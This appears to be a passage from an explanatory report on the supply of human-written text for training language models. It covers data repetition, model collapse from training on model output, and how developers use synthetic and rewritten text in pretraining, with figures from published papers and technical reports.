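It is harder to say whether developers have used up the good text. Epoch's 10–40% range means that the indexed web has between 51 trillion and 204 trillion usable tokens, not counting repeated training on the same text. The newspaper's claim was also only about English. If half of the usable text were English, the low estimate would give about 26 trillion English tokens, and a large developer could plausibly have used nearly all of them. The high estimate would give about 100 trillion.

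"Good" can also mean text that a developer has clear permission to use, and there is much less of that. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) describe the collection in *Common Corpus*, about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or permissively licensed material, as the largest open pretraining collection of its kind. A looser standard allows much more text. Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) offer 30 trillion tokens of web text in almost 200 languages.

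Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known statement about data running out in a conference talk in December 2024. He said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing and there was only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel but didn't estimate how much was left. According to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said in April 2024 that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the data used to train AI was growing by 200% a year, or tripling.

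Both men were talking about supply, and neither showed that another trillion tokens of good text would be useless. Developers' choices since then suggest they still want more. In 2026, Microsoft AI pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-written text and chose not to use synthetic text at that stage. It said it wanted the model to learn from human knowledge, not from imitating other models.

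DeepSeek's case bears most directly on the newspaper's explanation. The company pretrained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, turned to reinforcement learning, and then gathered more than twice as much text for V4. The report doesn't give a full breakdown, so some of the additional text may be synthetic. But DeepSeek describes a larger multilingual collection and an effort to find long documents such as scientific papers, so it evidently had not run out of useful human text when it built R1. OpenAI and Google might have been closer to running out.

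The plateau at around 30 trillion tokens in the table is also weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. Developers might have run out of good text, or they might have gained more by spending their computing power on reinforcement learning. Epoch's analysis suggests that a shortage would not stop progress at once. If the supply were stuck at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still improve models by making them bigger, with gains equivalent to up to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before they levelled off.

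### Using the same text again

The easiest way to stretch the supply is to train on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

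They fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated set is worth:

effective tokens = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about 3.7U tokens of new text, so the repeats are on average about 91% as good as new text. Sixteen passes (R = 15) are worth about 10.5U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

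Heavy repetition helped less in newer experiments than in earlier ones. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each training run on repeated text with a run on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when a model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it had 300.

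They also found that repetition can do damage, which the older formula can't represent. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter did worse. With a billion tokens of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Repeating one chunk several times before moving to the next did much more harm than spreading the repeats out.

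A developer that trains ever larger models on the same text should therefore expect to repeat it less. Epoch's upper limit of five thus seems too high for the largest models, though Chai and Xiong's models were hundreds of times smaller than those. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so neither study shows how repetition affects the recall of rare facts.

Better training methods can get more out of the same text too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that repeating the data, using larger models, guarding more strongly against memorising and pooling several models' predictions together needed 5.17 times less data than the standard method. The experiment used 200 million tokens, about a 150,000th of what Microsoft used. The researchers predict from fitted curves that the gain would hold with more data.

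### Code, private text and video

Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in computer code could double the effective amount of training data, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language. Developers already train models on a lot of code, so today's models probably reflect much of that gain.

Microsoft AI and DeepSeek both list licensed text as a source alongside public data, but neither says how much it contributes. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding all private posts and messages would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. They doubt developers will get most of this text, since using private messages would violate people's privacy and rival companies control the platforms. Paying people to write would be slower still, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and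 cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The team estimates that the stock of video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, counting each second as 30 tokens, which implies about 45 trillion seconds. Speech at 150 words a minute comes to roughly 3 tokens a second, so transcripts would yield about 140 trillion tokens if someone talked throughout every video. Silence, music, repetition and poor material would reduce that a lot. The team concludes that images and video together aren't plentiful enough to prevent a shortage.

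### How much of the new web is AI-written

Epoch's estimate of the stock excludes text written by AI, but a program that collects web pages can't directly identify who wrote them. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36.5 trillion a year, though much of that would never appear on a public page.

Using 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, the marketing firm Graphite estimated in October 2025 that AI-written articles had overtaken human-written ones among new articles in November 2024, and that their share had roughly levelled off since May 2024. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found some AI-written text on 74% of 900,000 new pages from April 2025, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. The estimates differ partly because Graphite counted an article as AI-written only if the detector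 attributed more than half of it to AI.

Both estimates depend on software that guesses from the wording whether a text was written by AI. Graphite tested its detector on articles from before ChatGPT and found that it wrongly flagged 4.2% of them as AI-written. It missed 0.6% of the articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. If those error rates held across the web and the detector flagged 50% of articles, the true share of AI-written articles would be about 48%. The error rates may differ elsewhere, because the AI-written test articles came from one model and nobody had edited them. A detector is likely to miss more text from newer models, or text that a person has reworked.

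Developers who want human text face the same difficulty. Microsoft AI tries to remove AI-written pages, and DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when models train on model output. With Graphite's error rates, a filter given 50 human pages and 50 AI-written pages would remove about two human pages and keep less than one AI-written page on average. If it instead missed a fifth of the AI-written pages, about ten would remain, making up roughly 17% of the filtered text.

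## What happens when models train on their own output

Some AI-written pages will get past any filter, so new models learn partly from text that older models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known warning about this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, July 2024). They describe model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses the rare content in the tails of its data. In late collapse, its output narrows until it has little in common with the original data.

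### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up over the generations. Statistical error arises because a model generates only a limited amount of text, so some rare things never appear in it. Expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to the heights of toddlers and adults together predicts many people of in-between heights, though there are few. The third source is the training procedure, which can produce a poor fit even if the model is flexible enough and the data unlimited. Limited sampling alone only loses content, but a poor fit can also add content that was never in the data.

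The team tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process for about nine generations.

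Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles brought OPT's perplexity down from 115 to 34. When no original data was kept, later generations lost performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". That probably means perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or by 40%, though it is unclear how these figures relate to the 34. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, they found only minor degradation.

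The sample outputs suggest a more dramatic decline than the averages do. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the first model, trained only on human text, had already written that an 18th-century church dated from the late 19th century. The samples show that later models drifted off topic, but not how much more often they got facts wrong.

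### How a rare fact disappears

A simple calculation shows why rare facts go first. Suppose a model copies its training data perfectly, and each generation trains on a fresh random sample of the last one's output, always of the same size. If a fact makes up one of M items, the chance that M random draws all miss it is:

(1 − 1/M)^M ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

A fact that survives a generation may have one or more copies, and each copy faces the same risk in the next. If x is the chance that a single copy has left no descendants after some number of generations, the chance after one more is e^(x − 1). This chance is 37% after the first generation, then 53%, 63%, 69% and 73% after the next four. A fact that starts with ten copies disappears only if all ten lines die out, and the chance of that by the fifth generation is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%.

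| Copies at the start | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 5 | Gone after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

The dataset stays the same size, so extra copies of the surviving facts replace the facts that are lost. Of the facts that start with one copy, the 27% that last five generations end up with nearly four copies each on average. A model trained on that data would get fewer distinct facts and more repetition of those that remain.

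Real models differ from this example in several ways. They don't copy perfectly, so they can garble a fact as well as drop it. They also often favour likely words, which should make rare facts vanish faster. But a developer can make losses less likely by generating more text. With twice as much text, a fact that appears once has a 14% chance of being missed in the first round, and with five times as much, it has a 0.7% chance. The example also assumes that people stop writing and that nobody keeps the old data. A model that is missing a fact might decline to answer instead of giving a false answer, although the bound for facts seen once suggests that a calibrated model would often guess.

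Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the same kind of calculation, which biologists use for genes that spread or die out by chance. Le used very simple models that pick each word from the frequencies of two- and three-word sequences, trained them on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and followed them for 12 generations. Random sampling alone predicted the share of rare words left in the training data to within three percentage points throughout. These are the results at the end:

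| Human text in each new training set | Rare words left | Rare words in the human text alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | |
| 10% | 49% | 15% |
| 30% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |

The mixture with 30% human text kept almost twice as many rare words as the human part alone would have supplied. Copied text can therefore preserve words that a developer short of human text would otherwise lack.

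Le also repeated the OPT-125m experiment without giving the models any human text to continue. Perplexity rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations, much more than in the *Nature* experiment, which used human-written prompts in every round. With 10% human text, perplexity levelled off at 68, and with 50%, at 52. Even with no human text, OPT kept 59% of its rare words, more than the 33% expected from random sampling. Each generation started again from the original pretrained model, which had learned words that later dropped out of the training data.

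### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In the *Nature* experiment's harsher condition, each new dataset replaced the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that it is more realistic to assume that model-written text piles up beside the human text. They compare the two cases in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy examples. The first model learns from real examples, and later ones learn from answers that earlier models produced, with new noise added each time. The first model's error is:

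E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Here σ² is the amount of noise, d is the number of inputs and T is the number of examples added per generation. With replacement, an earlier proof gives the nth model an error of n × E₁, because each generation passes on all its noise and adds the same amount again. If the data accumulates, the error is:

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The nth batch is only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum of these additions stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many batches there are.

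The benefit of adding data could come from having more of it. To check this, the team considered a case in which each dataset is entirely synthetic but grows at the same rate as the accumulated one. The sum then becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
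| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

(Figures are multiples of the first model's error.)

The team found a similar pattern when they trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Test loss rose when each new set of stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. This is stronger evidence than the regression, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, and kindergarten-level stories contain few facts for a model to lose.

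A test on pictures of faces was less reassuring, because error still rose slowly when the data accumulated. The pictures still varied in broad features such as gender, but they stopped showing details such as glasses. A model can lose uncommon content while its average error stays quite low.

### When a small synthetic share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier result, also for linear regression. They asked whether larger datasets keep helping if a fixed share of the data is synthetic. With n examples in total, many more than the d inputs, the error is roughly:

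σ²d/n + p²c²

The synthetic share is p, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers differ from the real ones. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so past some point a larger dataset no longer helps unless the synthetic share shrinks too. They conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can lead to collapse in this sense.

By the same formula, a 1% synthetic share does little harm. The share is squared, so the floor is a ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data. If σ² and c² are equal, the two terms match at 10,000 examples per input. At a 10% share they match at 100, so the floor becomes important with far fewer examples.

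This result doesn't contradict the one for accumulating data, because the two make different assumptions about whether synthetic text improves as datasets grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues follow many generations with a fixed amount of data per round. In their formula, the error still goes to zero as that amount grows, because a model trained on more data writes better data for its successors. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the quality gap fixed however much data there is. Pages that GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023 won't get more accurate, which favours Dohmatob's assumption. But a developer can filter those pages out or generate better text with a newer model, and Dohmatob's formula allows for neither.

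Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories. When they added synthetic stories, the models improved more slowly with more data, and the researchers expect the improvement would eventually stop. At a larger scale, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text doesn't necessarily make a model worse at predicting text.

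### Disagreements over the definition

According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), collapse is inevitable if synthetic data completely replaces real data, but not if even 1% of the data is real. Dohmatob's team warns that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Both can be right because they use "collapse" differently. The first means error that grows from generation to generation, and the second means error that stops falling as a dataset gets bigger.

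In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) identified eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Some are based on average error and require any increase, a catastrophic increase or unlimited growth. Others are based on changes in the range of a model's output, such as losing rare content or producing things the original data would never contain. Another is that the benefit from more data flattens out. In one study of image models, a measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's team said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

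The *Nature* experiment has the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues read the preprint as showing that OPT's perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this isn't collapse if the word means unlimited error or the loss of rare content. It is collapse if the word includes output that the first model would never have produced, which the experiment found. Two of the group's four members had also worked on the paper about accumulating data, so they weren't neutral, but their point about definitions doesn't depend on which side is right.

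They also estimate how long total collapse would take, meaning that a model repeats one item forever. In the perfect-copying example, the number of generations is proportional to the size of the dataset, so with web-sized data it would take trillions of generations. Rare facts can disappear much sooner. A fact with one copy has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, however large the dataset is.

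They make a similar distinction in their own forecast. They don't expect average performance to fall catastrophically, but they do expect models to lose some rare content and can't say how much or how fast. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, from August 2026, still states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. In Dohmatob's formula, though, a small share causes a small and stable loss, and discarding the synthetic data removes that loss.

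### Which setting is closest to real training

Total replacement is the least realistic assumption, because developers can keep their older collections and Common Crawl's archive still holds pages from before ChatGPT. Accumulation is closer to what happens, but the proof assumes that each model trains on all the data so far, which would make the twentieth training set 20 times as big as the first. Disclosed training sets stopped growing at around 30 trillion tokens. A developer with a training set of fixed size has to choose which of the accumulated text to use, and model-written text could displace some of the human text.

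Schaeffer and colleagues call this case accumulating and subsampling. They report that test loss appears to stabilise in experiments, though nobody had proved that it must. This is much better for rare facts than replacement, because if one training set misses a fact, the original page is still in the archive and the next set can include it.

How a developer selects model output for training also affects how much rare material survives. In Le's OPT experiment, discarding a random half of the output did almost no harm, and 57% of rare words remained after ten generations. When Le kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% remained. Developers' quality filters are more varied, but any filter that favours typical-looking text risks removing rare facts along with low-quality text.

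The model each generation starts from also matters. *SIGMA* (2026) reports only a mild drift towards narrower output over 50 generations when every round restarted from the same base model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared models trained on their own output with controls trained on real text for the same number of rounds. After five generations, perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for the larger Gemma-2-2B, so repeated training alone can't explain the damage. But both experiments fine-tuned existing models, whereas a model pretrained from scratch starts without an older model's knowledge or accumulated errors.

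### Whether the models get facts wrong

Perplexity is a poor measure of factual accuracy because it averages over every token. Suppose one token in 200 states a rare fact, and the model's probability for the right token falls from 50% to 1%. The model now almost never gets the fact right, but its perplexity rises by only 2%. The main experiments by Shumailov's, Gerstgrasser's and Dohmatob's teams all relied on perplexity or similar averages. A few smaller studies have measured factual accuracy directly.

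The clearest is Le's experiment with 2,000 invented people, each of whom lives in one of 50 cities. Because the people don't exist, OPT-125m couldn't have known the answers from pretraining. Half of them appeared only about once in a full set of training text. Le asked where each person lived and counted the city the model thought most likely, averaging over generations six to ten. In some runs the facts never changed, and in others 40% of the people moved between generations:

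| Training | Correct, nobody moves | Correct, 40% move | Outdated city, 40% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human text | 55% | 53% | at most 3% |
| 30% human, restarting from the pretrained model | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| 30% human, continuing from the last generation | 65% | 28% | 21% |

("Human text" here means new sentences that state the current facts.)

When nobody moved, replacing 70% of the human text with model output raised the share of wrong answers from 45% to 81% in the models that restarted. Some of that increase must come from having less human text, and Le doesn't report how a model would do with the remaining 30% alone. Models that continued from the last generation did better than those given only human text, probably because they had seen several rounds of human text by then. When people moved, remembering earlier rounds hurt these models, and over a fifth of all answers gave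 an old address.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own output. They tested it on 500 questions about history, geography, religion and general facts. Accuracy fell while the answers stayed fluent and in the right format, and it fell sooner with more synthetic text. One model trained on half synthetic text assigned a 95% probability to the right answer to a question about ancient India in the second generation, but 98% to a wrong answer in the eleventh. The starting model had also got that question wrong, so the example shows unstable answers as well as lost knowledge.

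When the training text was mostly about religion, accuracy on religion questions fell by 0.05 points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general text. However, every run used at least 25% synthetic text, so Keisha and colleagues can't separate the harm done by synthetic text from ordinary forgetting during repeated fine-tuning.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) did include that control in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models over four generations to answer medical questions from a supplied passage. When the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, trained on its own answers, the share of disease and chemical names in its answers that also appeared in the passage fell by 24 percentage points. That share rose by 9 points in the control, which kept training on human answers. The self-trained model's answers also grew from 42 words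 to 60, while the control's got shorter.

Adding names that aren't in the document looks like the kind of hallucination Vectara's summary test measures, though Bhandari and Lingthep counted only exact matches as supported, so a correct synonym would count as unsupported. They say their results don't establish a rate of clinical hallucination. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) found that models trained only on synthetic clinical notes lost rare conditions within five generations and became falsely confident.

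Le's test always took the most likely city as the model's answer, so it couldn't distinguish a model that would have said "I don't know" from one that would have made up an address.

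## Generated text in large-scale pretraining

In most of the collapse experiments, researchers trained each model on the previous model's output. Developers who deliberately put generated text into pretraining give the generating model more input. Some have it rewrite documents that people wrote, so the facts should come from those documents. Others give it a topic and have it write something new, often in the style of a textbook, and the facts then come largely from the model's memory.

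### How developers make it

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes how to rewrite fact-rich text. Moonshot splits long documents into pieces, because a model can lose information when it rewrites a long text in one go. A model then rewrites the pieces in order, following prompts that call for different styles and points of view. Moonshot joins the rewritten pieces and checks that each passage keeps the original meaning.

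Rewriting can also improve mediocre pages. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA sorted web pages by quality and had a model apply five rewriting prompts to the second-best tier, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Before releasing the data, NVIDIA had a model filter it again for quality. That removed about a tenth of the tokens and slightly improved test scores.

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained partly on about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style text generated from a list of 20,000 topics.

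The main difficulty with this method is getting variety, since a model given the same request a million times writes much the same thing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (no relation to Kimi K2), describes one solution. Each request for a programming exercise combined one of 1,304 programming concepts, a random snippet of real code and random settings such as difficulty and subject. The team generated 259 million exercises this way, and even exercises on the same concept shared only about 1% of their five-word sequences. The generating model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, still ended 73% of the exercises with "Good luck!", which the team had to remove.

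Some developers use both methods. According to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SK Telecom had a small model rewrite Korean web pages. The company also prompted larger teacher models on topics taken from users' questions and science textbooks, to draw out what those models had memorised.

### Which kind helps a model learn

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues compared the two methods by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated the text. It rewrote web pages as Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and it wrote short textbook chapters from outlines based on other web pages. The team then shuffled the generated text together with ordinary web text in fixed proportions and measured loss:

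| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten text only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten, two-thirds web | Reached the same loss 5–10 times faster with large datasets |
| Textbook-style text only | Clearly higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Higher loss |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rewritten text in the training data was around 30%. For textbook-style text, the best share was often under 5% in the smaller experiments and rose with scale. A more capable model didn't necessarily generate better training text. Llama 3 8B did better than the 3B version, but the 70B version did no better than the 8B, and its Wikipedia-like prose was worse.

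Kang and colleagues conclude that textbook-style text shows some of the patterns predicted by research on model collapse, and that rewritten text doesn't. The textbook result depends on the proportion, since a mixture with one-third textbook-style text eventually beat web text alone. Their fitted curves predict that, with unlimited data and model size, every mixture would reach a lower loss than unfiltered web text. Dohmatob's team expected the opposite from a fixed synthetic share, though this prediction from the fitted curves is extrapolated from runs of at most 200 billion tokens.

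The web text in this study was unfiltered, which makes rewriting look better than it might otherwise. Rewriting a bad page partly cleans the data, and a developer could get some of the same benefit by throwing out bad pages. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison in which the developers continued training one model on 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text, question-and-answer rewrites of the same documents, or a mix of both. The average scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%, respectively. The developers chose the original text because it did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics.

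Applying results from small models to large ones is also risky. In the curves the K2-Horizon team fitted to predict how mixtures would perform at scale, the best of three mixtures for a model with 1.5 billion parameters became the worst for one with 32 billion. Mathematics and question-and-answer data helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more valuable as models grew.

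### Why a fact needs several wordings

Loss doesn't show whether a model can answer a factual question. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this in a series of papers called *Physics of Language Models* (2023). They pretrained a model on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about some of them, and then asked it about the others. To answer, the model had to extract facts it had seen only in the biographies.

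With one version of each biography, the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five versions that varied the wording and sentence order, it answered more than 96.6% correctly. This is probably because a model that always sees a birthplace after the same words can learn to finish the sentence without connecting the place to the person. When the wording and order change, the person's name is the most reliable clue to the birthplace.

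Shuffling the sentences of a single biography without rewording them made the answers worse. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining from the start gave over 85% accuracy, even with only one version of each biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this mixed training to studying to pass a test. In ordinary web text, a rare fact may well appear in only one wording and without a matching question.

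Moonshot tested rewriting with real facts. Starting from an early version of Kimi K2, it trained on Wikipedia text in three ways and measured accuracy on SimpleQA:

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewriting | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewritings | 1 | 28.94% |

Each fact appeared in training about ten times in all three cases, so the 5-point gain came from how the text was written. But about 70% of that gain appeared with a single rewriting repeated ten times, even though the wording didn't vary. The rewritten prose may have been easier to learn from, or the model may have been trained on the originals earlier in pretraining, in which case the rewriting added a second wording. The extra gain from ten different rewritings was about 67 questions out of 4,326, small enough that chance could explain much of it.

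SimpleQA also favours rewriting Wikipedia, because most of its questions are about obscure facts that appear there. *Kimi K2* doesn't give the number of wrong answers, so the result shows better recall but not necessarily fewer hallucinations. In the actual training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice, so the ten-rewriting result doesn't describe the finished model.

*Recycling the Web* (2025) reports gains on tests more closely related to hallucination. Adding the best tenth of a rewritten collection to the best tenth of the raw text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA from 23.4% to 26.6%, and on a set of knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. The mixture contained more distinct text than the raw set, which may explain some of the gain. An equal amount of additional human text might have helped as much.

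### Phi-4

Microsoft went much further with Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) report in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that 40% of its training tokens were synthetic and another 15% were rewritten web pages, so generated text made up more than half of the total. Ordinary web text made up 15%, books, papers and similar sources made up 10%, and code, some of it also synthetic, made up 20%. The main synthetic collection had only about 290 billion different tokens, and Microsoft trained the model on them nearly 14 times.

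The resulting model was strong at mathematics but weak at recalling facts. Phi-4 scored 80.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while GPT-4o, its larger teacher model from OpenAI, scored 74.6%. On SimpleQA, Phi-4 scored 3.0, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o and 7.6 for Phi-4's predecessor, phi-3.

The SimpleQA score makes Phi-4 look worse than it is. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Abdin and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that always guesses and gets 6% right, for a score of 6. If training made it abstain on 94% of questions, answer 3% correctly and answer 3% incorrectly, its score would fall to 5.6, even though it would give 3 false answers per hundred questions instead of 94.

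Microsoft trained Phi-4 to refuse trivia questions it couldn't answer reliably. It first ran the model several times on each question to measure how often it was right. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a polite refusal and an unanswerable version of the question, for example one that replaced Amelia Earhart with an invented name. In fine-tuning, Phi-4 learned to give the correct answer where it was usually right already, and to refuse where it was usually wrong or the question was unanswerable. Further training on pairs of responses favoured correct answers over refusals, and refusals over wrong answers.

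According to Abdin's team, this training greatly reduced Phi-4's hallucinations on SimpleQA, although the model had scored higher before it. Phi-4 still sometimes invented a biography when asked about a plausible name.

Before choosing the final mixture, the team trained models with 7 billion parameters on different combinations of text. They kept a quarter of each mixture fixed and varied the rest. These are the changes in score, in points, relative to the final mixture:

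| The part that varied | MATH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text only | +4.0 | −3.0 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | +1.2 | −3.7 |
| Synthetic text and ordinary web pages | −0.7 | +6.9 |
| All three in equal parts | −5.4 | +3.3 |

Replacing some of the synthetic text with ordinary web pages lowered the MATH score by 4.7 points and raised the TriviaQA score by 9.9. The newspaper described a similar trade between mathematics and facts, but this one came from the choice of pretraining text, before any reinforcement learning. The ratio of loss to gain varied, as the equal mixture lost more in mathematics and gained less in trivia. The team picked these four results from many, and the results show recall rather than how often a model stated something false.

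Rewritten web pages didn't preserve trivia in this experiment, but they helped in another by the same team. A 13-billion-parameter model trained without ordinary web text scored 14.8 points below phi-3 on TriviaQA. When half of the training text was rewritten web pages, the gap was 7.7 points. Abdin and colleagues also say that models trained only on synthetic text hallucinated more, but they don't say by how much.

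### gpt-oss

OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 had a similar imbalance between reasoning and recall. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these results without web browsing:

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, right | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| PersonQA, right | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

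If these figures are shares of all questions, the 20b model declined to answer only about 2% of questions on SimpleQA but 31% on PersonQA, so it was able to abstain.

Some outside observers have suggested that OpenAI pretrained these models largely on synthetic text, as Microsoft did with Phi-4, and that this explains the errors. This is conjecture, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the text was synthetic. OpenAI itself attributes the errors to the models' small size, as it did with o4-mini.

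Other models' scores are inconclusive. In the tests by Yao's team, Qwen3-32B also got 6.7% of SimpleQA right with thinking on, so the 20b model's recall isn't unusually poor for its size. Llama 3.3 70B got 21.9%, higher than the 120b model, but the settings differed, and size is only one influence on a model's recall. Poor recall and strong reasoning would be consistent with training on heavily synthetic data, but also with a small model whose training concentrated on science and code.

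### What developers disclosed in 2026

Developers of several open-weight models have since said how much text they generated. The Korean company Upstage gives its figures in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) breaks down the 8 trillion synthetic tokens in that model's training data. SK Telecom describes the successor to A.X K1 in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

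| Model | Pretraining text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open (January) | 19.7 trillion tokens | 4.5 trillion, with a share of up to 64% in later phases |
| Trinity Large (February) | 17 trillion | Over 8 trillion, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text |
| A.X K2 (August) | 8.2 trillion | Some, but the share is undisclosed |
| K2-Horizon (November) | 22 trillion for four of its six models | About 10 trillion |

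A developer can leave out some of the text it generates or, as Microsoft did, use the same text many times, so the amount generated can differ from its share of training. Developers also have no standard approach. Microsoft AI, a different part of Microsoft from the one that made Phi-4, used no synthetic text when it pretrained its 2026 model. The table omits OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they don't publish comparable figures.

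Much of this text supplements ordinary human writing rather than replacing it. About 3.3 trillion of K2-Horizon's generated tokens are solutions to a set of 250 million mathematics problems, or study guides and dialogues based on those solutions. Few people write out every step of their thinking, so more web pages wouldn't supply much of this material. A computer program produced more than 80% of the problems from templates, and many involved only checking whether a large number was prime.

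To prepare *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) for tests, NVIDIA generated questions and answers modelled on the training portions of public datasets and added them to a 100-billion-token stage of pretraining. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 30.8% to 41.9%, while average mathematics scores barely moved. NVIDIA didn't use the held-out test questions, but training on similar ones may have taught the model the format as well as the science.

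### How many errors the text contains

A rewriting model can add something that wasn't in the source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measured this on 1,000 documents that a 1-billion-parameter model had reformatted. Before reinforcement learning, the model stayed faithful to the source only 34.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning without a reward for faithfulness raised that to 55.0%, and adding the reward raised it to 96.1%. Developers can therefore get faithful rewrites even from a small model, but they have to train or select for faithfulness.

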